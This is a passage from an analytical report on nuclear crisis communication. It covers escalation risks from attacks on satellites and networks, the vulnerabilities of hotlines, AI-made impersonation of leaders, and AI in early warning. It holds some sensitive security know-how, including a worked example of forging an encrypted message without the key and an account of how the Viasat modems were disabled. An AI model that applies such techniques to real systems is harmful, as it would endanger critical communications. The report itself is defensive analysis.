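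These are hypotheses, and the evidence so far is more encouraging. Schneider's review of studies of real cyber operations, war games and surveys found little sign that hacking makes crises more violent. But most of that work is about crises in general, and nobody knows whether the finding holds for nuclear command systems. The war games in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* suggest that misplaced certainty can matter as well as fear, because a state that thinks it has secretly disabled its enemy's nuclear forces may conclude that it can safely strike first.

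### Ladders and wormholes

The strategist Herman Kahn described escalation as a ladder of 44 rungs, from a minor crisis to all-out nuclear war. Rebecca Hersman argues in *Wormhole Escalation in the New Nuclear Age* (2020) that a conflict may now skip most of these rungs, moving suddenly from hacking or disinformation to a nuclear crisis.

One of Hersman's examples is a "front-door" attack, in which an adversary spreads false stories to make the public doubt whether the president and the nuclear command system are reliable, without breaking into the system's network. The government finds these stories hard to refute because so much about the system is secret. Her other worry, which is closer to Acton's, is that a state might shoot down a surveillance aircraft or blind a sensor for conventional military reasons and then find that its enemy was also relying on it for nuclear warning.

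The war in Ukraine has partly tested these ideas. As the full-scale invasion began in February 2022, a cyberattack that several governments blamed on Russia disrupted the Viasat satellite network, which the Ukrainian military used, and affected customers in other countries. *Parameters to Assess Escalation Risks in Space* (Raju, 2025) describes two Ukrainian drone attacks in May 2024 on radars that warn Russia of incoming missiles. Russian doctrine suggests that such an attack could bring a nuclear response, and worried American officials cautioned Kyiv.

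Neither these events nor the raid on the bombers led to nuclear use, which counts against the idea that any attack on a nuclear system causes sudden escalation to the nuclear level. But Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Moscow had no reason to see the drones as the start of a Ukrainian nuclear strike. Moscow would view the same damage from American missiles very differently.

### An early-warning satellite goes silent

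Suppose that China and the United States are close to war over Taiwan, and an American early-warning satellite stops transmitting. It is in geostationary orbit, about 36,000 kilometres up, where it stays over the same part of the Pacific. A few days earlier, a Chinese satellite moved close to it without prior notice. *Escalation Risks at the Space–Nuclear Nexus* (Raju and Wan, 2024) reports that American, Chinese and Russian satellites have approached one another in that orbit without coordination.

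The table gives five possible causes.

| Cause | What the United States may see | What China may know |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | A failing part in the last data, or nothing unusual | That it did nothing, if it has noticed the failure at all |
| Debris | A sudden tumble or change of orbit; the fragment may be too small to track | The same tumble, if its telescopes are watching |
| Jamming | Noise on the radio link, and a healthy satellite when the noise stops | The unit responsible knows, but the diplomats may not |
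| Cyberattack | Strange commands or log-ins at a ground station, perhaps days later | One intelligence service knows, and may be unsure what its own code did |
| Physical attack | A missile launch some hours earlier, or a close approach by another satellite, and then perhaps fragments | The leaders presumably gave the order |

Washington could soon rule out a missile from the ground, because it would take hours to climb that high and other satellites would probably have seen it launch. Jamming usually shows up in the signal. A fault, a small piece of debris, a cyberattack or a hostile act by the nearby satellite would be harder to identify, and engineers could spend weeks trying. Raju and Wan note that people used to attribute most satellite failures to natural causes such as radiation, but that experts now expect failures to raise suspicions of malice even in peacetime.

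American leaders would therefore rely heavily on what they already believed about China. In an invented example, the satellite has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing by itself on any given day. In a quiet year, leaders might put the chance of a Chinese attack on it that day at 1 in 100,000. If it then went silent, the chance that China had attacked it would be about 1 per cent. In the Taiwan crisis, they might start from 1 in 500, and the same silence would put the chance of an attack at about 67 per cent. The difference comes entirely from the politics. If a second satellite failed an hour later, few people would believe it was a coincidence, though a solar storm or a shared software fault could explain both failures.

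Raju proposes judging how escalatory an attack on a space system is by its target, the weapon used, its effect, and its consequences for civilians and the environment. On the first day, Washington would be sure only of the target and would not know how long the outage would last. Raju considers an attack on a nuclear command system extremely escalatory whatever the weapon. The United States would still have other satellites and its ground radars, but a country with only a few warning satellites would be much worse off.

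Washington could call Beijing on the leaders' hotline, the defence telephone link or a separate space line. But asking whether China was responsible would reveal that the United States had lost part of its view of the Pacific, which China might not have known if it was innocent. A call would also go against habit. Raju and Wan describe a culture in the space sector of not disclosing cyberattacks, or even acknowledging them, because operators worry about their reputations and prefer to keep the details classified.

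China would be in an especially awkward position if its spies had broken into the satellite's ground station two years ago but had only read data since. Admitting this would reveal that China had broken into an American nuclear warning system, end its access and prove that it could have done the damage. If Beijing denied everything and the Americans later found the code, they would probably assume that it had lied about the attack too. The official who answers the telephone may not know about the intrusion, and even the spies may not be certain that their code didn't crash something.

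If China did attack the satellite to weaken American missile defences, it would want Washington to know that it had no nuclear intentions. But saying so would mean admitting to an attack on the United States, and a government preparing a nuclear strike would send the same reassurance. China would find it easier to deny the attack or not answer.

Both governments might do better to leave the question of guilt for later. Washington could ask China to move its satellite away, and China could do so without admitting anything. American telescopes could then confirm the move. This would give the Americans a reason to worry less about the next satellite, though it would not explain what had happened to the first.

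### The message of 31 October 2016

The United States and Russia have had three communication lines for cyber incidents since Presidents Obama and Putin agreed on them in June 2013. Their computer emergency teams, which deal with attacks on networks, would exchange technical information. Their nuclear risk reduction centres would pass on questions about incidents that seemed to threaten national security. A secure telephone line would connect the White House's cybersecurity coordinator with a deputy secretary of Russia's Security Council. The US nuclear risk reduction centre, which is part of the State Department, also maintains the link between the emergency teams, according to the blog post *Obama used a cybersecurity link for the first time to warn Russia* (2016).

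With so many links available, accounts of the 2016 warning disagree about which one Obama used. The best evidence points to the risk reduction centres. CyberScoop reports that the White House sent a message over their line on 31 October, eight days before the election. A news report on the Election Law Blog supports this and adds that the two governments rarely used the line. The line carries e-mail, so the Kremlin was right that nobody had used a red telephone.

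The message was about hacking aimed at the election systems of American states. The 2013 agreement was meant for this kind of incident, since an intruder in a voter database may be only reading it or preparing to change it.

The warning was less clear than the channel used to send it. NBC Philadelphia summarised it as a threat to treat interference with the vote as an act of war. An American official quoted milder wording: "International law, including the law for armed conflict, applies to actions in cyberspace." The message added that the United States would hold Russia to those standards. Officials in Moscow could have read this as a threat of war or as a routine statement of law. Even a senior American intelligence official described the message as muddled, according to emptywheel's *One Day After Senior Intelligence Official Leaks Details of “Red Phone” Call* (2016).

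An official told the *Washington Post* that Russia's reply was "noncommittal". James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, later told Congress that the activity seemed to have tailed off. But the administration had also publicly accused Russia on 7 October, which may have had more effect than the private message. Or Russia may never have intended to alter the vote. The line let the two governments exchange a warning and a reply, but there is no good evidence that the warning changed Russia's plans.

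### Contacts for satellites and networks

Much less is publicly known about the direct space link between the United States and China. American officials said in 2015 that the two countries had set it up so that warnings of possible collisions would no longer have to go through the Chinese foreign ministry. Neither government has reported using it in a crisis.

Even routine contact about satellites can fail. In December 2021 China complained to the UN that its space station had twice had to dodge Starlink satellites, owned by the American company SpaceX. The United States replied that it had seen no significant risk of collision and knew of no earlier Chinese attempt to contact it or SpaceX. China said it had sent several e-mails and got no answer.

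There has been some progress since. In October 2025 a NASA official said that China's space agency had for the first time contacted NASA about a possible collision, and had offered to move its satellite if the American one stayed put. Engineers can make such an offer without accusing anyone, but the military owners of a secret warning satellite have much less freedom to compare orbits with a rival.

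Companies complicate these contacts because they may control the satellite or hold the data that a government needs to explain an incident, and because they make their own decisions. Raju recalls that SpaceX founder Elon Musk said in 2023 that the company had refused a Ukrainian request to extend Starlink coverage to Sevastopol, in Russian-occupied Crimea. An adversary could easily have mistaken the refusal for a US government decision. A Pentagon promise about a commercial satellite would mean little unless the company kept it.

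The UN opened a worldwide directory of contacts for cyber incidents in May 2024. Each government that joins can name a diplomat and a technical expert, and the UN checks from time to time that they respond. Wan notes that regional security bodies have been setting up similar contact points over the past decade. The directory could help two states without a direct line to each other, and a technical expert can ask about suspicious traffic without involving a minister. But being listed does not authorize a contact to discuss a nuclear warning system. In the case of the silent satellite, the expert would probably have to refer the question to the people who are reluctant to answer it.

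### Does dual use deter an attack?

Some people think entanglement makes shared systems safer, because no sensible government would risk nuclear war to win a conventional battle. Hersman and colleagues write that policymakers long assumed adversaries would leave nuclear command satellites alone. Washington has encouraged that assumption. *The Space–Nuclear Nexus in European Security* (Raju and Grego, 2025) explains that the United States aims to deter all "strategic attack" and that its 2018 nuclear review connected the term with attacks on early-warning systems. The 2022 review kept the term but didn't define it.

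This argument has some merit. No state has ever physically attacked another state's satellite, although several have the weapons to do it. Shared networks may also calm a crisis by giving leaders more sensors to help them tell a false alarm from a real attack. Durkalec, Péczeli and Radzinsky (2022) conclude in *Nuclear decision-making, complexity and emerging and disruptive technologies* that new technologies could encourage restraint in some situations and nuclear use in others.

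But the United States, Russia and China have not fought one another directly since they came to depend on satellites, so their restraint mostly shows how they behave in peacetime. In a war, blinding the enemy would be worth much more. Acton thinks the American threat of 2018 is so disproportionate that adversaries may dismiss it as bluster. Governments may also expect to get away with jamming and hacking, which they can stop or deny, and Raju and Wan say that all three powers consider such interference essential to modern warfare. Ukraine's attacks on the Russian radars show that the threat of nuclear retaliation can fail to deter even a country without nuclear weapons.

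Deterrence can't prevent technical faults or debris strikes either, and it can make them more frightening. If American leaders are convinced that only a government ready for nuclear war would interfere with their warning satellites, they will be more alarmed when one breaks and they suspect an attack.

Separating nuclear from conventional systems would have the same drawback. A satellite that served only nuclear warning would be a poor target in a conventional war, so an attack on it could hardly mean anything except preparation for a nuclear one. Schneider also expects separate networks to make a deliberate first strike more tempting, because the attacker would know exactly what it was disabling. Separation may no longer be practical anyway. Hersman cites a two-year study which found that nuclear and conventional systems depend on each other too much for separating them to be the main remedy.

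States could also agree not to hack each other's nuclear command systems. Washington and Moscow had initial discussions about this in 2021, according to Wan. Acton supports such a norm but admits that it would be very hard to define and put into practice. His simplest proposal, which requires no agreement between states, is for each military to teach its own commanders that an attack on their satellites may have a conventional purpose, and that their attacks on the enemy's satellites may look like the start of a nuclear war.

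## How can the lines be cut, hacked or faked?

After the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States raised the alert level of its forces. President Putin wanted reassurance about the alert, but the White House could not reach President Bush aboard Air Force One, as Bracken (2020) recounts in *Communication Disruption Attacks on NC3*. Condoleezza Rice, Bush's national security adviser, spoke to Putin instead from the White House bunker and later recalled him saying that Russia was standing down its own exercises.

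### Four classes of failure

The Institute for Security and Technology sorts communication failures into four classes by their cause.

| Class | Cause | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Operational | People run, maintain or rehearse the system badly | On 11 September 2001 the North American air defence command asked three times for a civil aviation official to join an emergency call. One joined after 14 minutes and knew nothing about the emergency procedures |
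| Accidental | Something breaks or happens unexpectedly | In 1961 the US Strategic Air Command lost contact with the air defence command and with three missile-warning stations, and wondered whether an attack had begun |
| Adversarial | Somebody attacks the system | In 2020 North Korea blew up the office where its officials and South Korea's had worked side by side |
| Institutional | Habits, fears or missing rules keep people from using the system | President Macron of France used WhatsApp to write to other leaders |

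The four classes overlap. The institute uses the noisy military telephone line between India and Pakistan to illustrate wear and tear, missing upgrades and lack of trust, which fall into two of the classes. One failure can also lead to another, since people avoid a bad line and then forget how to use it.

All four may look the same to the caller, because nobody answers. *Crossed Wires and Rising Escalations* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) describes a February 2026 exercise in Geneva in which diplomats, policy experts and technologists played four fictional nuclear-armed countries in a crisis that began with damage to undersea cables. As more equipment failed, the players found it harder to tell deliberate deception from a technical fault. Some considered using social media or public speeches, but these were hard to believe. Intermediaries could vouch for a message but took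 too long. The institute promotes its own back-up system and chose a scenario in which one would help, so the exercise is more useful as an illustration of the problem than as evidence of its scale.

The institute thinks the easiest failures to fix are operational and institutional, such as poor maintenance, forgotten skills and uncertainty about who may send a message. A government can deal with many of these without negotiating with its adversary. Murphy's November 2026 report, the institute's latest, concentrates on the threat from new technologies and makes political and technical recommendations.

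### Cables, satellites and power

A hotline message needs a working terminal, a local cable, a ground station or long-distance fibre, and the same equipment at the other end. All of it needs electricity. The Washington–Moscow line has two satellite links and a fibre-optic cable, which protects it well against separate faults. If each route had a 1 in 100 chance of being out on a given day, the chance of losing all three would be one in a million. But if there were also a 1 in 10,000 chance of a single event disabling all three that day, such as a fire at the terminal, that event would be a hundred times more likely to cut the line than three separate faults.

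In 1961, a motor overheated at a relay station in Colorado, and Strategic Air Command lost contact with a warning station in Greenland. The command thought it had several independent lines, but they all ran through that relay station. The crew of a bomber flying near the Greenland station reported that there had been no attack.

Shared equipment also explains much of the damage from the 2022 attack on Viasat's KA-SAT network. KA-SAT is a commercial satellite and the attack did not damage it, although the institute describes the incident as the hacking of a Ukrainian military satellite. According to Viasat, the intruders got in through a badly configured remote-access system on the ground, then sent customers' modems management commands that overwrote part of their memory. Tens of thousands of modems across Europe stopped working, including those that let a German company monitor 5,800 wind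 turbines. Viasat shipped nearly 30,000 replacements.

A hotline has only a few terminals, so its operators can guard them more closely than a company can guard modems in people's homes. But two satellite links are not really independent if they use the same type of modem or the same management software. And operators can replace a ruined modem during a missile's half-hour flight only if a spare is already in the building.

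An electromagnetic pulse could damage equipment over a much larger area. When a nuclear weapon explodes above the atmosphere, its gamma rays knock electrons out of air molecules below. The Earth's magnetic field bends the electrons' paths, which makes them give off an intense burst of radio energy. Wires and aerials pick up this energy and carry a surge into the electronics attached to them.

In July 1962 the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton weapon 400 kilometres above the Pacific. Street lights went out in Honolulu, about 1,400 kilometres away, and radiation damaged several satellites. An explosion at that height has a line of sight of about 2,200 kilometres in every direction, so one over Nebraska could affect most of the continental United States. American war games during the Cold War often opened with Soviet explosions there, according to Bracken.

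The electromagnetic pulse from a high-altitude nuclear explosion can damage the electronics at either end of an optical fibre, although it does not affect the light inside. Long undersea cables also have amplifiers that need electric power. It is hard to say how much would fail, because the last such explosion was in 1962 and electronics have changed greatly since. The Institute for Security and Technology reports that several states now have non-nuclear pulse weapons and could use them early in a conflict. These have a much shorter range, so an attacker would have to get one close to a terminal or ground station.

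### Attacks that cut communications by accident

Bracken, who teaches at Yale, wants governments to distinguish attacks meant to disrupt an enemy's communications from attacks that disrupt them as a side effect. During the Cold War, American officers feared that the Soviets might deliberately disrupt their communications by hitting Washington, the telephone network and the power grid along with the bombers. The surviving American forces could then have managed only a "ragged" response.

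Bracken's example of a side effect is 11 September. The terrorists wanted to destroy symbols of American power, but their attacks also disrupted the government's communications. By coincidence, the air force was loading live nuclear warheads onto bombers for an exercise at the Louisiana base where the president's plane was going to refuel. The Pentagon wanted to raise the alert level, but it first had to secure those weapons, and it could not reach the president. Bracken doesn't know whether Russian intelligence noticed the activity at the base, but he thinks it probably did.

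He wants planners to estimate and justify damage to communications much as they do civilian casualties, though he does not propose a ban on attacking communications. Without such an estimate, civilian leaders may approve a "conventional" attack without realising that it will also cut off the people who control the enemy's nuclear weapons. Attackers also have a selfish reason to take care, since enemy leaders cannot receive an offer to stop fighting if they have lost contact with the outside world, or act on it if they have lost contact with their forces.

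The distinction is more useful to the attacker's side than to the victim, who loses the same lines either way. An explanation afterwards would help only if it reached the victim. A hotline is most likely to be lost as a side effect of an attack on something else. Few governments would gain by destroying their own line to the enemy, but they might well attack a ground station or satellite that carries the hotline and is also used by the enemy's forces.

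### What encryption can and cannot protect

Someone who wants to read or forge messages has to leave the line working. The first hotline encrypted messages with one-time tape, which no advance in mathematics can break if the operators use it properly. In the 1940s the Soviet Union weakened the same kind of encryption by issuing some of its one-time key pages twice. If two messages use the same random digits, combining the intercepted texts cancels the digits out and leaves a mixture of the messages, which a codebreaker can try to separate. American and British codebreakers read parts of about 3,000 Soviet messages this way.

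Even a perfect one-time tape does not prevent forgery. In the earlier example, the tape 01101 turned the letter 10110 into 11011 on the line. A forger who correctly guesses the letter and wants it to read 10111 can flip the last digit without ever seeing the tape. He sends 11010, and the receiving machine combines it with 01101 and prints 10111. Guessing is easy when messages begin with a standard greeting or follow an agreed format. To expose such changes, the sender can include a check value with each message, calculated with more secret digits, which will no longer match if anyone alters the text.

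One-time tape is also inconvenient, because couriers have to deliver it and it uses up one random digit for every digit of the message. Modern ciphers such as AES (the Advanced Encryption Standard) protect any number of messages with one short key. Public-key methods let two computers agree on a key over an open line, and they let a sender add a signature that others can check but not forge.

These methods are secure only while some calculation takes an attacker too long to finish. RSA, a widely used public-key method, depends on the difficulty of finding two large prime numbers from their product alone. Nobody has proved that this has to be hard. Cryptographers trust such methods because many people have tried to break them and failed. AI systems are now being used to try to break them too.

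### The weaknesses announced in December 2026

In July 2026 researchers at the AI company Anthropic used one of its models to find a serious weakness in HAWK, a digital signature method designed to withstand attacks by future quantum computers. They also improved an attack on a shortened version of AES. Neither result affected systems in use, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026).

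The next announcement did concern cryptography in use. In a joint statement with its competitor OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in "some of the cryptography that protects the internet" while testing unreleased models. They named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new American post-quantum cryptography standards, which use different mathematics.

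Three days earlier, American agencies had said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat", as Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds*. Yet the same day, the NSA (2026), the US signals intelligence agency, urged those who run the country's most sensitive networks to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum methods. It warned that adversaries are already storing encrypted messages so they can decrypt them once they are able to.

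Derek Johnson (2026) writes in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* that outsiders do not know whether the weaknesses break the affected algorithms or only make them somewhat less secure. He also describes a separate Anthropic paper on theoretical weaknesses in two post-quantum algorithms, including ML-KEM, which the NSA has announced no plans to abandon. The replacements are therefore the best methods available, but their security is not certain.

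No effect on any hotline is publicly known, and neither the companies nor the NSA mentioned hotlines. Any effect would depend on which algorithms are weak and which ones each line uses. Messages encrypted with one-time keys would stay secret whatever the mathematicians discover. If a line relied on a broken signature method, an attacker with access to the connection might forge a message.

Forgery would be worse than eavesdropping in a crisis, because a false message does its harm at once, while a message decrypted after the crisis has passed usually does little. Governments may disagree. The Institute for Security and Technology observes that many states consider the interception of a sensitive message riskier than its failure to arrive. If so, merely suspecting that the encryption is weak could stop leaders from using a line that works.

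The NSA also warns that some devices have signature checks built into their hardware, so owners may have to replace that hardware. For a hotline, two rival governments would have to agree on the new equipment and install it together. Washington and Moscow took more than six years to bring their satellite circuits into service.

### Hoax calls with and without AI

On 28 November 2008, while gunmen were still fighting Indian forces in Mumbai, Pakistan's president, Asif Ali Zardari, took a threatening call from a man who said he was India's foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee. Pakistan put its air force on high alert. Mukherjee said he had never made the call. The Pakistani newspaper *Dawn* later reported that the caller was Omar Saeed Sheikh, a militant imprisoned in Pakistan for the murder of the American journalist Daniel Pearl, and that he had used a mobile phone in his cell.

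Two Russian pranksters, known as Vovan and Lexus, have fooled many leaders since then. In 2020 they called the Polish president, Andrzej Duda, posing as the UN secretary-general, António Guterres. They reached him again in November 2022, posing as President Macron, while NATO was still working out who had fired a missile that had just killed two people in a Polish village. Duda's office said he became suspicious and ended the call.

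The institute cites the Guterres call as a deepfake, an AI-generated imitation of a real person's face or voice, along with video calls in 2022 in which European mayors thought they were talking to the mayor of Kyiv. Both examples are doubtful, because the pranksters had been imitating people without AI for years and German journalists traced the pictures of the Kyiv mayor to a real interview. The hoaxes got past the staff of presidents and mayors because nobody checked the caller properly, a problem that existed long before AI could copy a voice.

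AI has made such imitations easier to produce and more convincing. In September 2024 Ben Cardin, who chaired the US Senate's foreign relations committee, joined a video call with someone who looked and sounded like Dmytro Kuleba, until recently Ukraine's foreign minister. Cardin grew suspicious when the caller pressed him on whether he supported firing long-range missiles into Russia. In June 2025 somebody used AI to imitate the voice and writing style of Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state. The State Department told its diplomats that the impostor had contacted at least five people, including three foreign ministers, through the messaging app Signal. Officials said the attempts had failed.

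These calls and messages came over ordinary telephones, apps or video services. To use a dedicated hotline, an impostor would have to break into a terminal or the connection, and then deceive operators who exchange test messages all day. The danger is greater when a hotline is down or was never set up, and leaders take whatever call comes in.

In a King's College London study, experts scored ten emerging technologies, and a clustering algorithm grouped them by their likely effects in a future crisis. The most dangerous group contained technologies that distort information, including deepfakes and false satellite signals, according to *Emerging technologies could risk catastrophic nuclear escalation* (2021). The ranking reflects expert opinion and used Britain as its example. One worry was that a fake in a classified intelligence feed could make leaders distrust everything their own agencies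 told them, though no such fake is publicly known. Leaders who have heard about deepfakes could also dismiss a genuine warning, or a government could disown a real call as a forgery.

### When a third party wants a war

If *Dawn* identified the caller correctly, the 2008 hoax was probably an attempt to make two nuclear-armed states fight. Strategists call a nuclear war catalytic when a third party sets it off between two others and hopes to stay out of it. During the Cold War the main fear was that a small nuclear power would deliberately draw the United States and the Soviet Union into war, as James Johnson (2021) explains in *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War*.

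Johnson's modern example is a false report from 2016, in which a website called AWD News wrote that Israel had threatened Pakistan with a nuclear attack if it interfered in Syria. Khawaja Muhammad Asif, Pakistan's defence minister, believed it and reminded Israel on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear power too. Israel's defence ministry replied that the report was fictitious. With no hotline between them, the two governments had this exchange in public.

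Johnson expects AI to let less skilled groups carry out such deception. He also thinks leaders are more likely to fall for it when they have too much information and too little time, because they then rely on quick, intuitive judgements. So far, though, no catalytic nuclear war has happened, and neither the 2008 call nor the 2016 article led to fighting. Both frauds failed once someone checked with the supposed author of the threat. In 2008 Condoleezza Rice, by then secretary of state, did so by telephoning Mukherjee.

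A more capable deceiver would send the false threat and disable the line between the victims at the same time, so that they couldn't check whether the threat was real. That takes far more skill than a hoax call, though in some places damaging a busy undersea cable might be enough to disable the line. Pairs of states without a direct line already lack this way to check.

### Leaders on messaging apps

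The institute says that official equipment is often so outdated that senior leaders text each other on commercial apps. Macron changed phones in 2021 after reports that he was a possible target of the Pegasus spyware. The institute says in one passage that the spyware got into his phone, and in another only that he was concerned it had. The second version is safer, because the presence of his number on a leaked list of possible targets does not prove a successful attack.

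Apps such as WhatsApp and Signal encrypt messages so that only the phones at each end can read them. Spyware on either phone can still read the messages after the app has decrypted them. Encryption also does not prove that an account belongs to the person named on it, as the false Rubio showed. Users also make mistakes. In March 2025 American officials planning air strikes on Yemen accidentally added the editor of *The Atlantic* to their Signal group.

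Governments and companies can also switch the apps off. China blocked Signal in 2021 and Russia did so in 2024, so an app that works well in Paris may be useless for reaching Moscow or Beijing. Still, leaders who text each other regularly know how to get each other's attention. An app would be reasonably safe for a message that only asks the other leader to go to the secure line, as long as nobody takes any other action because of it.

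### Proving who is on the line

The institute recommends biometric checks, in which a device scans part of the sender's body before it transmits a message. It rates iris scans high for security and low for risk of misuse. It rates voiceprints medium for security and high for risk of misuse, although they would be among the easiest to introduce across countries. A voiceprint should not be the only check, because AI can now copy a voice from a recording and there are many recordings of every leader.

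A scan of the American president's eye would also give the other side only indirect proof of his identity. Moscow would receive a signed message from an American device stating that the scan had succeeded, and would have to trust the device and the signature. To check the scan itself, Moscow would need the president's biometric data, which he would be unlikely to give to an adversary. If the president were dead or out of reach, a system that recognised only him would lock out his successor. It would therefore need to recognise several people, each of whom would be another target for an attacker.

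Code words are simpler. Two governments can exchange sealed lists in advance and use each word once, so an eavesdropper gains nothing by repeating it. The words have to be secret but also within reach, which is hard to manage. General Hugh Shelton, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that around 2000 the White House lost the card with the president's nuclear authentication codes for months. The institute also suggests preset codes for particular messages, such as "No launch detected". These reduce the risk of mistranslation but cover only situations that someone has anticipated.

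In a call-back procedure, the person who receives a call hangs up and rings a number already on file. This defeats most impostors, including those who fake their caller ID, and it would probably have exposed the caller of 2008. It fails if the attacker has taken over the real number or has an accomplice at the switchboard. The real caller may also be offended, or the other government may refuse to pick up, as Beijing has done. Staff are most tempted to skip the check when a president is angry and waiting, so they need to practise it on genuine calls. Bracken concluded from 11 September that drill and experience matter more than better software.

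None of these methods shows that the sender is telling the truth, but they let the two governments argue about what a message means without first having to establish who wrote it. Participants in Geneva wanted cryptographic proof attached at every stage of transmission, so that each office could check it automatically. The check would take seconds, while a call-back might take several minutes. Leaders can spare that long over a stray aircraft, but perhaps not while missiles are in flight.

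## What does AI change in the reading of signals?

In March 2026 Admiral Richard Correll, who commands US nuclear forces, told Congress that AI was "now integral" to his command's mission because it helps staff analyse and interpret vast amounts of data (quoted in Kimball 2026, *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*). In the quoted statement, he did not specify what staff do with the results. Three months later, Scharre and Depp (2026) wrote in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that nuclear uses of AI were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis and office work. Both descriptions could be right, since an analyst at the command may use AI every day while the systems that detect missiles and carry orders contain little of it.

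For crisis communication, the work of analysts matters as much as the launch system. Staff first have to establish that a message is genuine, which AI-made impersonation has made harder. Then someone has to translate it, compare it with sensor data and tell a leader what it probably means. AI can be used at any of these steps even if it has no role in launch orders.

### From the sensor to the president's desk

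Newer projects aim to filter and combine the output of America's semi-automatic early-warning systems. Agahi reports that in 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force that would use an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it was likely to be a missile. In September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced plans for technology that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence and find connections analysts might miss. Neither project is known to be in service.

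AI is further along in ordinary intelligence work. Scharre and Depp write that the US military used it for analysis and planning in Iran. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) lists a June 2025 Pentagon contract with OpenAI for AI agents that combine intelligence and support decisions. That contract is not specifically nuclear, but a president in a nuclear crisis would also ask where the enemy's ships and aircraft were, and the people answering might use such tools. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) explains that the Pentagon's strategy for linking command networks across the armed forces relies on AI to "make sense" of incoming information, and that one of the strategy's five lines of effort is to integrate nuclear command into those networks.

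Most writing about AI in nuclear forces is inference. *AI and nuclear command control and communications P5 perspectives* (2024) says that older AI techniques are already part of the NC3 systems of the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain. It expects much larger problems from deep learning, in which systems learn patterns from large amounts of data and often produce results their makers can't explain. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) calls AI's role in nuclear operations "an emerging reality", but its examples come from the conventional wars in Ukraine and Iran. Kimball fears that leaders short of time could be given a list of counter-moves devised by algorithms. He attributes that idea to advocates of AI, not to a known government programme. Machine translation would be an obvious aid on a hotline,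 but there is no public evidence that any government uses it there.

### Missile minutes and hotline minutes

The table compares the time available after a missile warning with the time real hotline exchanges took. The figures for missiles and the president's decision are common estimates.

| What happens | Minutes |
|---|---|
| An intercontinental missile flies to its target | About 30 |
| A missile flies from a submarine near the coast | Perhaps 10 to 15 |
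| A US president decides whether to launch before the warheads arrive | Fewer than 10 |
| A Soviet message gets from the Moscow operators to Johnson, roughly translated (10 June 1967) | 12 to 21 |
| Johnson and his advisers settle an answer (same morning) | 11 to 45 |
| Average gap between messages (same morning) | About 38 |
| Nixon answers Brezhnev (23 October 1973) | 34 |
| Johnson explains the aircraft near the *Liberty* and gets a reply (8 June 1967) | 80 |

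The president has much less than the full half hour to decide because satellites have to detect the launch, officers have to assess it and brief him, and an order to fire land-based missiles has to go out before the incoming warheads hit those missiles. Nobody in 1967 or 1973 could have asked a question and read the answer in that time.

E-mail has removed the transmission delay. Suppose each side now needs five minutes to draft a message and five to translate the one it receives. A question and its answer then take 20 minutes. Machine translation could cut that to about ten if the other leader is already at the terminal, but that is still all the time the president has. Faster translation would therefore help most in crises that last hours or days, such as the one in 1967.

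Machine translation could also give the sender some idea of how the recipient will read a message. A drafter could run the message through several translation systems, translate the results back and rewrite any sentence whose meaning had changed. Human translators would still have to check the result, because a fluent mistranslation is harder to spot than a clumsy one.

AI might save more time by giving earlier warning. If software detected in satellite pictures that missile launchers were leaving their garrisons, a government could ask about it hours before any launch. But software that can track launchers continuously can also help to target them. Kimball warns that such tracking could make states doubt that their own forces would survive an attack, which would give them a reason to strike first in a crisis. If Washington called Beijing earlier because it had tracked Chinese launchers,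 Beijing might mainly learn from the call that they were no longer hidden.

Officials may also use the minutes they save to act sooner. The Nuclear Threat Initiative worries that AI could shorten decision times until people have to rely on it to keep up. AI will not make missiles fly faster, so the danger is mainly in the days before a launch, when one side thinks the other can plan and order an attack in an hour instead of a day. The tightest deadline comes from a policy of retaliating before the incoming missiles explode. Blair (2018), in *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, wanted to keep American presidents from being pushed into retaliating in haste. A president who is prepared to wait for the explosions and retaliate from submarines gains more time than any software could provide.

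### The false alarm of September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Soviet warning satellites signalled the launch of a missile from the United States, and then four more. The computer gave the warning its highest reliability rating. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the satellite control centre near Moscow, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He later explained that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, that he distrusted a system the military had rushed into service, and that the ground radars showed nothing. Investigators attributed the false alarm to sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

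The story comes largely from Petrov himself, who told it years later and admitted that he had not been certain. Officers above him would also have had to believe the warning before anybody fired. As far as is known, nobody in Moscow used the hotline to ask Washington about it.

Petrov drew on knowledge that was not in the satellite data. Agahi argues that AI may detect launches well but still lack the political and military context needed to judge whether a launch is a real threat. That is true, but in September 1983 the political context made the false alarm more believable. Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier, relations with Washington were terrible, and a different officer might have found an attack quite plausible.

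Better software might have caught the mistake. Agahi describes proposals to compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, and to look for unusual readings that indicate a faulty sensor. A program trained on many examples of sunlight on clouds could easily have outperformed Petrov, but without those examples it could have reported a false attack with as much confidence as the 1983 computer did. Engineers have plenty of data on test launches but none on a nuclear attack, so they can't fully test how well a warning system would detect one.

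The radars also mattered because they provided an independent check. Data fusion could remove it. If one program combines the satellites, the radars and the intelligence into a single assessment, the officer on duty may see "attack, high confidence" and have nothing independent to compare it with. Kimball quotes a warning from Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first directed the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, that such a combined picture "may create false confidence". Designers could avoid this by showing the officer each source separately, but they would lose some of the speed for which they wanted fusion.

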